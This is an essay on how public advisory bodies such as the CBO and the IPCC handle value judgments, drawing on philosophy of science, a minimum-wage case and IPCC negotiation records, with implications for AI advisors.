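# How human advisory institutions handle value judgments, and what this implies for AI advisors

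## What neutral advice promises and where value judgments enter

Governments rely on institutional advisors, meaning public bodies that inform or advise decision-makers, such as climate panels, budget offices, statistics agencies, intelligence services and ethics commissions. Most of them promise to inform decisions without taking sides. This promise is hard to keep because most policy questions involve value judgments, which are judgments about what is good, fair, important or worth its drawbacks. People now ask AI systems the same questions, so the companies that build these AI advisors face a problem that public bodies have worked on for decades.

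The philosopher Joe Roussos, in *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (2023), calls the promise of neutral advice the neutral advisor ideal. It combines two older ideas: that moral and political values should play no part in judging evidence (the value-free ideal), and that experts should inform decisions but leave them to politicians (a division of labour). Roussos finds two democratic reasons behind it. One is that the public will trust experts only if it believes they are seeking the truth. The other is that the values driving policy should come from voters rather than unelected experts.

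The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021), defines neutrality as refraining from judgments about moral and political values, and argues that it is in tension with usefulness. Scientists who describe only how acid rain has changed a lake's chemistry leave a lay reader unable to tell whether the lake is safe. Calling the change "damage" helps the reader, but it is also a value judgment.

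### A question about the minimum wage

Suppose a legislator asks an advisor whether the United States should raise its minimum wage. The federal minimum has stood at $7.25 an hour since 2009. In November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, an advocacy group, published *The new Congress can't tackle affordability without raising the minimum wage*, which urged the newly elected Congress to raise the federal minimum.

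Much of the question is factual. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of bills for the US Congress, addressed the factual parts in *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), its report on a bill to raise the minimum wage to $17 by July 2029. CBO expected the bill to leave 0.7 million more people jobless in an average week of 2029 and 0.4 million fewer people in poverty. Over ten years, low-wage workers would gain $238 billion through higher pay and lose $86 billion through reduced employment. Prices would rise most for goods and services that take a lot of low-wage work to produce, such as restaurant meals. The gains would go mainly to the poorest fifth of families, who would also bear most of the job losses, while the richest fifth would lose the most from higher prices and lower business income.

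All of these are claims about what would happen. They may be wrong, and CBO stresses how uncertain they are, but they are still factual claims. Value judgments enter when someone weighs the effects against each other. A better forecast would not settle whether one low-paid worker's lost job matters more than raises for a dozen others, or whether a dollar lost by a restaurant owner should count the same as a dollar gained by a family below the poverty line.

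A 2013 poll of leading US economists, run by what is now the Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago, asked a factual question and a more evaluative one about raising the minimum wage to $9. The panel split almost evenly on whether the rise would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs: 34% agreed, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain. Yet 47% agreed that the rise would be desirable on balance, and only 11% disagreed. Austan Goolsbee commented that the answer "depends what your social welfare function looks like", meaning your rule for adding up different people's gains and losses. Robert Hall noted that some fairly clean natural experiments had found no job losses, but he still objected to the policy because he thought somewhat more skilled workers would gain at the expense of the least skilled. The evaluative question also asked about the size of the costs,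 so the gap between the two results does not reflect values alone.

Economists dispute how much of the disagreement would remain if everyone accepted the same facts. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people mostly differ over what a minimum wage does, and that research could in principle settle the question. The economist Richard McKenzie, in the Cato Institute's *Was Friedman Wrong about Minimum Wage*, replies that some seventy years of studies have not settled it. This does not prove that values are the cause, since the facts remain contested too. McKenzie, who writes for a libertarian publisher, estimates that more than 95% of published studies find job losses. CBO, describing much the same literature, reports that many studies find little or no effect on employment and many others find substantial losses.

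### Where values enter a factual reply

Even if a cautious advisor answered only the factual parts, values would still enter the reply through the choice of question, the definitions, the methods and thresholds, and the presentation.

Someone has to choose which question an estimate answers. According to SHRM's *Minimum wage proposal cost jobs, CBO says*, an article from an association of human resources professionals, Senator Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican on the committee concerned, requested the 2023 estimate. An estimate of a bill compares it with current law. Several economists in the Chicago poll wanted a comparison with a larger earned income tax credit (a tax refund for low-paid workers) instead, but a legislator will see that comparison only if someone asks for it. Roussos describes a decision as a table with policies in the rows, possible states of the world in the columns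 and consequences in the cells, and points out that experts often help to formulate the policies as well as fill in the consequences. Someone also has to choose which consequences to include. CBO's online calculator, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, mentions depression, school completion and crime as outcomes that other researchers have studied and that CBO left out.

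Value judgments can also enter through definitions. CBO's "jobless" includes people who have given up looking for work, whom a count of the unemployed would miss. Its figure of 0.7 million describes an average week, so it could mean a small group shut out of work indefinitely, or a much larger group that moves in and out of jobs and earns more in the weeks it works. Many people would judge those two outcomes very differently.

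The poverty figure uses the official US definition, which compares a family's cash income before tax with a threshold. That measure counts a raise in full but not a loss of food stamps, although CBO expected the bill to cut federal spending on food stamps by about $6 billion over ten years. Value judgments also enter through words that both describe and evaluate. Pamuk gives "harm" and "risk" as examples, and "poverty" is arguably another, since calling a family poor suggests that someone ought to help.

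The choice of method can change the headline number. CBO ran 1,000 simulations, each with different assumptions about future wage growth and about how sharply employers cut jobs when wages rise. The mean loss was 0.7 million jobs and the median was 0.5 million. The mean is higher because it includes a small chance of very large losses, while the true figure is equally likely to fall above or below the median. CBO led with the mean in 2023, but its headline figure for an earlier $15 proposal, 1.3 million jobs, was a median, as Roll Call reported in *Raising the minimum wage to $15 could boost pay* (2019). Both statistics are respectable, but a legislator who fears mass layoffs has reason to prefer the mean over the median, which better suits someone who wants the middle of the range.

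Thresholds raise a similar problem. In the Chicago poll, David Cutler agreed that work would be a bit harder to find, but he was not sure how "noticeably". An advisor who must answer yes or no has to decide how large an effect, and how much evidence for it, would justify a yes. A reasonable answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, an issue philosophers call inductive risk.

Value judgments also enter through how findings are presented. The Democrats on the House education committee announced CBO's 2023 findings under the title *19 Million Workers Will Get Raise Under Raise Wage Act* (2023), and added that the bill would lift 400,000 people out of poverty. The Washington Examiner's *CBO report* opened its case against the bill with 700,000 lost jobs. Both overstated what the same CBO document had found. The 19 million combines 8.9 million workers earning less than the new minimum,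 some of whom would lose their jobs, with 9.7 million earning slightly more, only some of whom would get a raise. The Examiner reported a 33% chance of losses above 1.4 million jobs, but CBO's one-third also included the possibility that employment would grow, so the chance of losses that large was smaller.

Even when the figures are accurate, an advisor has to choose how to present them. McKenzie describes a study of California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers, which found that employment in the sector fell by 2.7%, or 18,000 jobs. Supporters of such laws tend to quote the percentage, and opponents the number of jobs. An advisor can print both, as CBO usually does, but still has to decide which to put first.

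### How advisors handle value judgments

An advisor who finds a value judgment in the work can abstain, separate, disclose or recommend. An advisor who abstains reports the jobs and poverty figures and leaves others to judge whether the trade-off is worth making. One who separates assigns the judgment to a different body or step, so that economists might estimate the effects while a citizens' panel decides how much weight to give the poorest workers. One who discloses states the judgment openly, for example that the estimate counts a dollar the same whoever receives it, and may also show the result under another rule. One who recommends makes the judgment and defends it, for example by arguing that the wage should be raised because the gains to poor families justify the lost jobs.

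The table places each institution under the approach it mainly uses.

| Institution | Main approach | What that means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments | Abstain | Describes the effects of policies and prescribes none |
| Legislative budget and research offices, such as CBO | Abstain | Estimate what a bill would do, without endorsing or opposing it |
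| National statistics agencies | Disclose | Publish the definitions and methods behind their figures |
| Intelligence analysts | Abstain | Assess events and threats, and leave the response to policymakers |
| Government lawyers | Recommend, on the law only | Commit to one reading of the law and argue for it |
| National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on treatments | Separate | Distinguishes scientific judgments from social value judgments |
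| National bioethics commissions | Recommend | Reach moral conclusions and defend them in public |
| Civil services | Abstain | Serve the elected government of the day, whichever party forms it |

Most of these bodies mix approaches. CBO abstains on whether a $17 minimum wage is a good idea, but it discloses that its mean and median differ and explains why. Roger Pielke's honest broker is an advisor who also abstains from the final choice, but who first does a great deal to clarify and widen the range of options.

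Each approach has its own weakness. Abstaining on the final question leaves in place the judgments already built into the definitions and methods. Separating facts from values works only as far as the two are distinct. Disclosure depends on the advisor noticing the judgment, and Pamuk warns that scientists may sincerely believe that their conclusions follow from the evidence alone. A recommendation is the easiest to see and to argue with, but it raises the question of who gave the advisor the right to make it.

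### What "neutral" can mean

Critics and defenders of an advisor often talk past each other because they mean different things by "neutral". The philosopher Gerald Gaus complains in *Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle* that people are for or against neutrality without agreeing on what it is. Three meanings matter most for advice.

An advisor may be neutral in intention, meaning that it does not set out to favour a side, or neutral in effect, meaning that its advice does not help one side more than another. It may also be neutral in a third sense, that all sides accept it as fair. Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), which is about states and ways of life, describes a policy that is neutral in intention but not in effect. Legislators establish an official church because they expect it to make the state more stable. They have no view on whether its teachings are true,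 so their intention is neutral in the relevant sense, but the policy still favours one religion over the others.

Advice can also be neutral in intent but not in effect. CBO's 700,000 figure could be useful to opponents of the bill even if the agency didn't wish to help anyone. A true finding often helps one side, and an advisor required to have equal effects would have to hide it, so the agency had no duty to even things out. It is better to treat unequal effects as a reason to check the work. The check can draw on Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, under which a state gives rival ways of life equivalent help or hindrance. The nearest equivalent for an advisor is even-handedness, which means applying the same standards to opposing sides of a contested question. For example, an advisor that requires three studies before reporting job losses should also require three before reporting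 that poverty fell.

Acceptance differs again because it depends on the audience. Both parties quoted CBO's report, which suggests that each expected the agency's name to carry weight with the public. But seeking acceptance can make advice worse. Pamuk cites research by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues on scientific assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and sea-level rise. The organisers of these assessments passed over scientists who had publicly voiced political views, even when they were the most competent people available. An advisor could also win acceptance by leaving out whatever would annoy a powerful reader.

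None of these kinds of neutrality is itself free of values. *Neutrality, Political*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a state cannot be neutral about everything if its principle of neutrality rests on equality or personal autonomy. Patten builds this limit into his account. He holds that the state should be neutral because people deserve a fair opportunity to direct their own lives, so it owes no neutrality to outlooks that would deny others that opportunity. An advisory body likewise has to decide which disagreements its neutrality covers.

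### The precedent for AI advisors, and the evidence

Institutional advisors are a useful precedent for AI advisors because they too serve people who disagree. CBO works for both parties in Congress, much as one AI system answers supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage. These institutions also have a record of failures and written rules that outsiders can compare with their conduct. AI companies have begun to publish their own neutrality rules, but their record is much shorter. An AI system that answers the legislator's question still has to define "jobless", choose the mean or the median, and decide what goes in the first sentence.

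Several kinds of evidence show how well these institutions have handled value judgments, but none is enough alone. Philosophical arguments can show that some value judgment is unavoidable, but not how much it matters in practice. Negotiation records show which words governments fought over, but are weaker evidence of their motives. Recalculating an estimate under another convention shows how the convention affects the result, but not which convention is right. Official inquiries can obtain documents that outsiders never see, but they usually follow a scandal or a disaster and so reveal little about ordinary work. Deliberation records preserve the reasons committee members gave, which may not be their actual reasons. Studies of officials often depend on what officials are willing to report, and experiments on the public measure reactions to short, artificial messages. Researchers can put thousands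 of questions to an AI model in a day, but its answers may change with the wording, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the results appear.

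## Philosophical arguments about value-free advice and the honest broker

### The value-free ideal

The promise of neutral advice rests partly on the value-free ideal, and discussion of that ideal usually starts with the early twentieth-century German sociologist Max Weber. As Roussos recounts, Weber distinguished four stages at which values might influence science: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis based on that evidence, and applying the results. Defenders of the ideal accept moral and political values in the first and last stages. A government may fund research on a pesticide because it cares about farm workers, and may later ban the pesticide because it thinks their health matters more than cheap food. In the two middle stages, defenders think scientists should rely on evidence and on epistemic values, which are qualities that make for good knowledge, such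 as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power.

Later philosophers sharpened the idea by separating the "context of discovery", where a scientist may get a hypothesis from anywhere, from the "context of justification", where only reason and evidence count. Heather Douglas explains in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that they wanted to keep science above the brutal cultural divisions of the 1930s and 1940s.

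Defenders of the value-free ideal have democratic reasons for it, but they also worry about wishful thinking. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, gives the example of Gilles-Eric Séralini, a longtime campaigner against genetically modified crops, who fed modified maize to rats for two years and reported a higher rate of cancer. The standard protocol calls for groups five times as large and a strain of rat less prone to cancer. Carrier concludes that the study would have pointed to cancer even if the maize were harmless, and suspects that Séralini's politics shaped the design.

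Some advisory bodies follow the ideal of value-free advice strictly. In 2001 Germany's Radiation Protection Commission debated the possible hazards of long-term mobile phone use. It looked for known causal mechanisms and epidemiological evidence of harm, but refused to recommend lower radiation limits as a precaution because it thought the desirable level of protection was a political question. Carrier calls this refusal "politically barren". The refusal also left a problem in the scientific work, since the commission still had to decide how much evidence would count as showing harm.

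### Rudner's argument from inductive risk

The American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot make that decision without moral values. He first set aside some weaker arguments, for example that choosing a research topic involves values, or that scientists are only human. A defender of the ideal can accept both and reply that the choice of topic comes before the science, and that a better scientist would resist personal bias. Rudner's own argument concerns something that scientists have to do as scientists:

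1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is a moral question.

Rudner compared a drug that may contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. We demand much more certainty about the drug because people could die if we are wrong. Statisticians also choose how much certainty to demand when they pick a significance level. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a one-in-twenty risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and the data don't determine that figure.

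Some simple arithmetic shows how values set the threshold. Suppose an advisor must either warn the public about a possible harm or stay silent, and let p be the probability that the harm is real. C_false is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed harm. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because a warning is a mistake only if there is no harm. Silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Warning is the cheaper choice when

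p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. If they are equally bad, it is 0.5. An advisor who puts the probability at 0.3 should therefore warn in the first case and stay silent in the second. Two advisors could agree on all the evidence and still give opposite answers to "Is it dangerous?" The formula assumes that correct answers do no harm and that both mistakes can be measured on one scale, which is hard to do when one mistake loses money and the other kills people.

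Governments have made both kinds of mistake. Pamuk's *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* recounts how, in 1976, the United States vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, with a vaccine later linked to a rare nervous system disease. The British government's main scientific advisory group did not recommend strict measures against COVID-19 until late March 2020, although government modellers had predicted 250,000 to 500,000 deaths. A reasonable decision can turn out badly, so neither outcome proves that the advisors set the wrong threshold. But neither group could have decided how cautious to be just by following the evidence.

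In this calculation, values change the threshold for warning but not the probability of harm. An advisor who is especially worried about missing a harm should warn at a probability of 0.3, but has no reason to report 0.3 as 0.6. The same distinction separates Rudner's argument from the complaint against Séralini. Roussos cites a similar distinction from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, between judging that data are good enough given what is at stake for people and accepting a conclusion because it pays well or helps a political cause.

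Rudner's second and third steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth is weaker. Betz (2013) points out in *In defence of the value free ideal* that a scientist facing an open choice could roll a die, and it isn't obvious which moral view that would express. A scientist could also follow the 5% convention without thinking. So the argument does not quite prove that every scientist makes a moral judgment. It works better as a claim about what scientists ought to do, since a die or a habit would be a careless way to decide whether to warn people about a poison. Douglas develops the argument this way. Other people have to consider the foreseeable harm that their mistakes might cause, and she sees no reason to exempt scientists.

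### Reporting the probability instead

The most important reply disputed the first step, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should instead assign probabilities to hypotheses and let the people who use the results decide what to do.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children and a vet to pet monkeys. Suppose the probability of live virus is 0.02. If the doctor thinks that infecting a child is 99 times as bad as throwing away a good batch, the doctor should use the vaccine only if that probability is below 0.01, and so should reject it. If the vet thinks that infecting a monkey is only nine times as bad, the vet's threshold is 0.1, and the vet should use it. A scientist who declares the batch "safe" or "unsafe"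 will give one of them the wrong advice, but both can use the figure of 0.02. The problem is worse for general scientific laws, which bear on so many decisions that no one could say how bad it would be to be wrong about them.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.02 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.02, which may also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious against his view and that the difficulties might be fatal to it. There was no satisfactory theory of how to assign such probabilities, and scientists do not work this way. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

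Jeffrey was right that a single yes or no cannot suit users with different stakes. His solution works well when the probability is well established. If the evidence puts it between 0.28 and 0.32, rounding to 0.3 changes neither decision in the warning example. But if the evidence would support anything from 0.05 to 0.5, the advisor's choice of figure can change the decision of someone whose threshold is 0.1, since 0.05 would reassure them and 0.3 would alarm them. Reporting the whole range is more honest, but someone still has to decide where the range ends.

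Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments. She generalises his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results, and distinguishes private from public decisions. Someone deciding privately can act on a vague hunch without stating it, whereas an advisor has to turn it into a number, a range or a phrase such as "likely". If an opinion falls between two categories on a fixed scale, the advisor has to round it one way or the other, and how serious each mistake would be is relevant to that choice. Steele calls the reasons for these value judgments pragmatic, which makes her conclusion more modest than Rudner's, since it applies to communicating science and need not apply to belief itself.

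### Value judgments inside the evidence

Douglas's restatement creates a bigger problem for Jeffrey because it places inductive risk much earlier in the research. Her best-known case is about whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Badano's *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* describes how toxicologists examined slides of rat livers and had to classify many that showed only borderline signs of cancer. Counting these slides as cancerous makes dioxins look more dangerous and could lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy could leave people exposed to a carcinogen. The researchers also had to choose a significance level and decide whether to assume that there is a safe dose.

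The probability such a study produces already depends on these choices, so a politician who receives the figure 0.3 cannot undo them by applying a different threshold. The same problem arises with computer models. Badano describes a choice between a climate model that better predicts gradual change and one that better predicts sudden extremes. Which is preferable depends partly on how much priority to give to preparing for the worst.

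Betz accepts that scientists would need value judgments to reach unhedged conclusions such as "dioxins cause cancer", but he denies that they have to reach such conclusions. He says they can instead count the borderline slides both ways, run several models and report the full range of results. They can also make conditional claims ("if we accept this rate of error, we find that...") or say only that an outcome is possible. His "frank scientist" tells policymakers which consequences of each policy are consistent with current knowledge and which can be ruled out, then leaves them to decide how cautious to be. Betz cites the IPCC's guidance on describing uncertainty as evidence that real advisors can do this.

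Douglas had already objected that a statement about uncertainty may itself be inaccurate, and that treating its errors as unimportant is a moral judgment. Betz replies that an advisor can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns" or "Africa is larger than Australia". Such claims could in theory be false, but policymakers don't need to worry about that. If Douglas is right, even deciding not to worry is a value judgment, but almost everybody shares it. If the aim of value-free advice is to stop experts from imposing contested values on voters, a judgment that no voter contests does little damage.

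Betz's method has practical drawbacks. CBO could make its forecast of job losses almost certain to be right by widening the range enough, but a range running from a healthy gain to several million lost jobs would be of little use to a legislator. Showing every combination of methods soon becomes unmanageable. Two ways of reading the slides, two models and two significance levels give eight results, and ten such two-way choices would give 1,024. Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, objects that fully hedged reports would be so complicated that policymakers would need interpreters, who would then have to choose which results to pass on. John also notes that hedging makes a claim secure only relative to the evidence a panel has considered, so the panel's rules for admitting evidence still matter.

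Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown reach a similar conclusion. They argue that scientific work involves such a complex series of judgments that their "complete deferral is unattainable" (quoted in Bschir and Lohse 2025, *On Elephants and Octopuses*). Politicians lack the time and the training to make them all. Betz's argument is therefore a good rule of thumb but not a complete defence. Advisors can hand over the few choices that most affect the result, such as how to count the borderline slides. Betz presents value-free science as an ideal to approach, and concedes that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty. He also leaves aside the separate objection about evaluative words such as "harm".

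Most specialists now reject the value-free ideal, at least in its strict form. Badano calls this a near consensus, while Brown cautions that the consensus is incomplete. One dissenter, Stamenkovic (2024), argues that philosophers who want a larger role for values should thoroughly assess the consequences of their proposals.

### Pielke's four roles

Even if advisors cannot avoid every value judgment, they must decide how far to involve themselves in the final choice. The political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles, which he illustrates with someone choosing where to eat. The table follows Roussos's account.

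| Role | Help for someone choosing a restaurant | When Pielke thinks the role fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Offers research on the basics of nutrition | People agree on values and uncertainty is low |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions, such as where the nearest vegan restaurant is | People agree on values, uncertainty is low and the question is clearly defined |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one restaurant, or for Thai food | Values conflict, uncertainty is high and the advisor advocates openly |
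| Honest broker | Describes all the relevant restaurants and leaves the choice to the diner | Values conflict and uncertainty is high |

Pielke doesn't think one role is always best. He accepts open advocacy by scientists who feel strongly about an issue, and objects mainly to "stealth" advocacy, in which an advisor presents a political preference as if it followed from the science. He suspects that people who call themselves pure scientists often do this. The ecologist Robert Lackey goes further and regards any policy advocacy by scientific advisors as unethical. He would have them write "change" or "decrease" rather than "damage".

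Pielke recommends that a body that has promised neutrality combine two of the roles, acting as a science arbiter on empirical questions and as an honest broker on policy questions. For example, a science arbiter would estimate the job losses from a $17 minimum wage. An honest broker would also describe the likely effects of a smaller rise, regional minimums, a larger tax credit for low-paid workers and no change.

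The line between advocacy and advice is sometimes unclear. In 2010 Pielke accused two climate scientists, James Hansen and Stephen Schneider, of mixing political advocacy with objective science. Betz (2010), in *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?*, called the allegations "highly misguided". Betz also defends the value-free ideal, and his later work suggests why the two positions are compatible. A scientist who says "If you want to avoid this harm, cut emissions" calls for action only from listeners who share the goal, and so doesn't choose the goal for anyone.

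Another objection to the honest broker is that choosing which options to list is itself a value judgment. Nobody can describe every restaurant in a large city, and a list of the "relevant" ones might leave out the expensive, the distant or the vegan. Roussos gives the example of replacing the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods. Engineers can propose designs only after someone has decided how rare a flood the barrier should withstand. If they assume a once-in-a-hundred-years flood, the minister may never see a cheaper, weaker design that some taxpayers might prefer. According to Pamuk, the advisory group in Britain's early response to COVID-19 did not seriously consider a lockdown, partly because it thought the public would not accept one. That political judgment left ministers with one fewer option to consider.

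Scientists cannot easily leave the list of options to politicians either, because seeing what is possible often takes technical knowledge. A talk at AAP (2026), the conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, described scientists as "necessarily involved" in selecting the actions and outcomes worth considering.

This objection shows that an honest broker is not value-free, but it doesn't make the broker equivalent to an advocate. An advocate tries to narrow the choice, while a broker who has left out an option has a reason to add it when someone complains. But a missing option is harder to notice than a bad argument. A broker can reduce this problem by publishing the rule for including options and inviting opposing sides to nominate their own, but must still decide where to stop adding options.

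### Whose values should advisors use?

Carrier tries to preserve most of the value-free ideal by having advisors adopt values without endorsing them. Advisors would take a social goal as a premise, work out what follows from it, and offer several policy packages built on different goals. In the warning example, one package would suit people who think a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and another would suit people who think the two are equally bad. The map-maker model developed for the IPCC also offers policymakers several options. This approach works when advisors know which values are in dispute and have the resources to prepare a package for each. Otherwise they have to use some set of values themselves, and philosophers disagree about which values those should be.

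One popular answer is that experts should use the public's values, since voters did not choose the experts. A toxicologist classifying borderline slides would ask how citizens weigh cancer against the cost of regulation. But citizens disagree, and averaging their views could produce a position that nobody holds. Some of their views may also be prejudiced. Badano argues that this approach shares several faults with the external conception of public reason, in which philosophers take people's existing beliefs as given and consider what those people could accept.

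Badano proposes a different kind of public reason, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and morality, so those who exercise political power should rely on reasons that others can accept despite that disagreement. He applied this duty to judges, legislators and candidates, among others. Badano extends it to scientists who are advising governments, and argues that they should base their value judgments on a conception of justice that treats society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people, and that does not depend on any particular religion or philosophy of life. Badano allows researchers who are not giving advice to use other values, but says they should disclose them so that advisors can filter them out.

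On this view, an advisor could set a low threshold for warning about dioxins because workers are entitled to protection, but not because pollution offends God. Public reason therefore limits the influence of experts' private convictions but leaves them considerable discretion. Reasonable people could defend a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, and Badano accepts that advisory committees may have to vote.

John doubts that advisors can swap one set of values for another. Many methods contain what he calls "as-if" value judgments, assumptions that nobody consciously made but that affect the results as a value judgment would. Experts trained in those methods may not be able to identify these assumptions, let alone replace them without weakening the expertise that makes their advice useful. For the same reason, he doubts that advisors can fully disclose their values.

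John's main example is the UK's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which in 2021 advised against vaccinating adolescents for COVID-19. The committee considered the direct health benefits to adolescents and followed the medical principle of doing no harm. It left out the effect on transmission and the benefit of not having to self-isolate. Ministers did not follow the advice, and he thinks they were entitled to weigh things differently, even though the committee's reading of the medical evidence was sound.

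John's solution is a model he calls "Weber's elephant", after the fable of the blind men who each feel a different part of the animal. In this model, governments consult several groups of experts, and each group makes a positive proposal that combines its science with its own values. Vaccine specialists might advise against vaccinating adolescents, for example, while education experts advise in favour. Politicians then choose between the proposals and take responsibility for the choice. This keeps Weber's division of labour between experts and politicians without requiring experts to be neutral.

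Bschir and Lohse agree with much of this but think the groups should talk to each other before advising ministers. They argue that different disciplines may not be describing the same problem, so a shape-changing octopus is a better image than an elephant. A modeller who has to answer a hospital doctor's questions is more likely to notice what the model leaves out. The combined panel would then offer ministers two or more scenarios, such as one that puts individual health first and another that gives more weight to the social costs of a long lockdown. Bschir and Lohse expect this to confuse ministers less than several conflicting reports would, and to make it harder for them to pick whichever report suits them.

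Their argument is plausible, but they support it mainly by reasoning rather than by comparing how the two kinds of panel have performed. In joint discussion, the panel also settles some of the value judgments internally, and an awkward position may disappear before ministers or the public hear of it. Separate reports avoid this problem. Some democratic theorists, including Pamuk, suggest that advisory committees should publish their votes or minority opinions, so that outsiders could at least see which views had lost.

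## Climate assessment: what the IPCC's negotiation records show

The IPCC decides by consensus, so it has no votes to publish, but dissenting governments can put reservations on record and outside reporters cover its meetings. These reservations and reports show where governments saw value judgments in climate science and how they dealt with them.

### The rule and the approval process

The IPCC calls its work "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". It can tell governments what a carbon tax would probably do to emissions, for example, but not whether to adopt one.

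The IPCC's original job was broader than it is now. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* (Târziu, 2024) lists three tasks that the panel's parent UN agencies gave it in 1988, including "to formulate response strategies". Several developing countries disliked this because, according to Pearce and Mahony in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, they feared that Western countries, which dominated climate science, would use the panel to dictate the terms of climate policy. India was among those that wanted the negotiations moved elsewhere. In 1990 a separate committee took over drafting the UN climate convention, and the IPCC concentrated on assessment and promised to be neutral about policy. The neutrality rule therefore began more as a response to worries about power than as a theory about facts and values.

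The split was never complete, because governments still approve the IPCC's main findings. Scientists write a long report for each of three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (ways of limiting emissions). Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments comment once more before the final meeting. At that meeting, delegates go through a Summary for Policymakers line by line, and any delegation can object to a sentence. The authors explain what they meant or suggest new wording, and smaller "contact groups" discuss the hardest passages separately. Delegates accept the long report without negotiating each line.

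The *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, describes one such meeting in Berlin, where 107 governments considered the mitigation summary. The summary's authors had written that burning fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010. Saudi Arabia wanted to start in 1970 and remove the words "fossil fuels". Germany and others replied that the latest decade mattered most to policymakers, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility". The final sentence kept the finding and covered both periods, giving a figure of 78% for 1970 to 2010 and adding that the share for 2000 to 2010 was similar.

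Brazil proposed that a footnote about comparing greenhouse gases repeat a statement from the IPCC's own physical science summary that the choice of metric and time horizon involves "explicit or implicit value judgments". The time horizon matters for methane, which traps a lot of heat but soon breaks down, so it looks much more important over 20 years than over 100. Delegates agreed only to say that all metrics have "limitations and uncertainties", which turned the disclosure of a value judgment into a technical caveat.

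### Lives in rich and poor countries

The second assessment, completed in 1995, caused a dispute about how to value deaths. Economists wanted to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming, so they had to express deaths in money. They used the "value of a statistical life", which they can derive from what people will pay to reduce a small risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a danger likely to kill one of them, the value is $1 million. Poorer people can afford to pay less, so the method gives their lives a lower value. The economists valued a life in a developing country at one-fifteenth of a life in Europe or America, according to a news article from the time, Down To Earth's *The report on the economic assessment of a global climate change meet*.

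The choice can reverse a conclusion. Suppose warming kills 1,000 people in a rich country, valued at $1.5 million each, and 10,000 in a poor one, valued at $100,000 each. The calculated loss is $1.5 billion in the rich country and $1 billion in the poor one, where ten times as many people died. These figures rest on the value judgment that ability to pay should affect how much a death counts. Giving every life the same value is also a value judgment, though one that many more people would accept.

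New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995) reported that delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary at a July 1995 meeting in Geneva. One of the economists, David Pearce, refused to revise the work and called the dispute "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". Another, Richard Tol, gave a more modest defence in India Environment Portal's *Choppy weather at climate meet*, saying that the IPCC's task was to review the literature, which was "largely silent" on the critics' concerns. Tol was right about the task, but a faithful review of a literature also passes on its value judgments. The Global Commons Institute, a small British campaign group, recalculated the damage itself to answer the economists.

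Governments approved a revised summary in Montreal that October. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of the British Parliament, the approved text reflected reservations about valuing lives differently. Some authors dissociated themselves from the summary because of the changes. Governments settled the matter by disclosing that the method was disputed, without agreeing on what a life was worth.

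### The burning embers diagram

The UN climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define how much warming is dangerous. A chapter on impacts in the IPCC's third assessment, published in 2001, included a diagram soon nicknamed the "burning embers". Its coloured bars showed when the experts who drew it expected various kinds of harm to set in as the world warmed. They blurred the colours to convey uncertainty and the part their own judgment had played. The experts meant to judge the impacts themselves and leave policymakers to decide which counted as dangerous.

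Reviewers disputed that the two judgments were so separate. A reviewer for the US government thought that even implying there was enough evidence to judge danger came too close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers complained that the diagram placed the start of dangerous impacts far too late. The argument resumed over the fourth assessment, when a US reviewer said the chapter verged on the "theological" and a German reviewer wanted it to engage more with the proposed 2°C limit.

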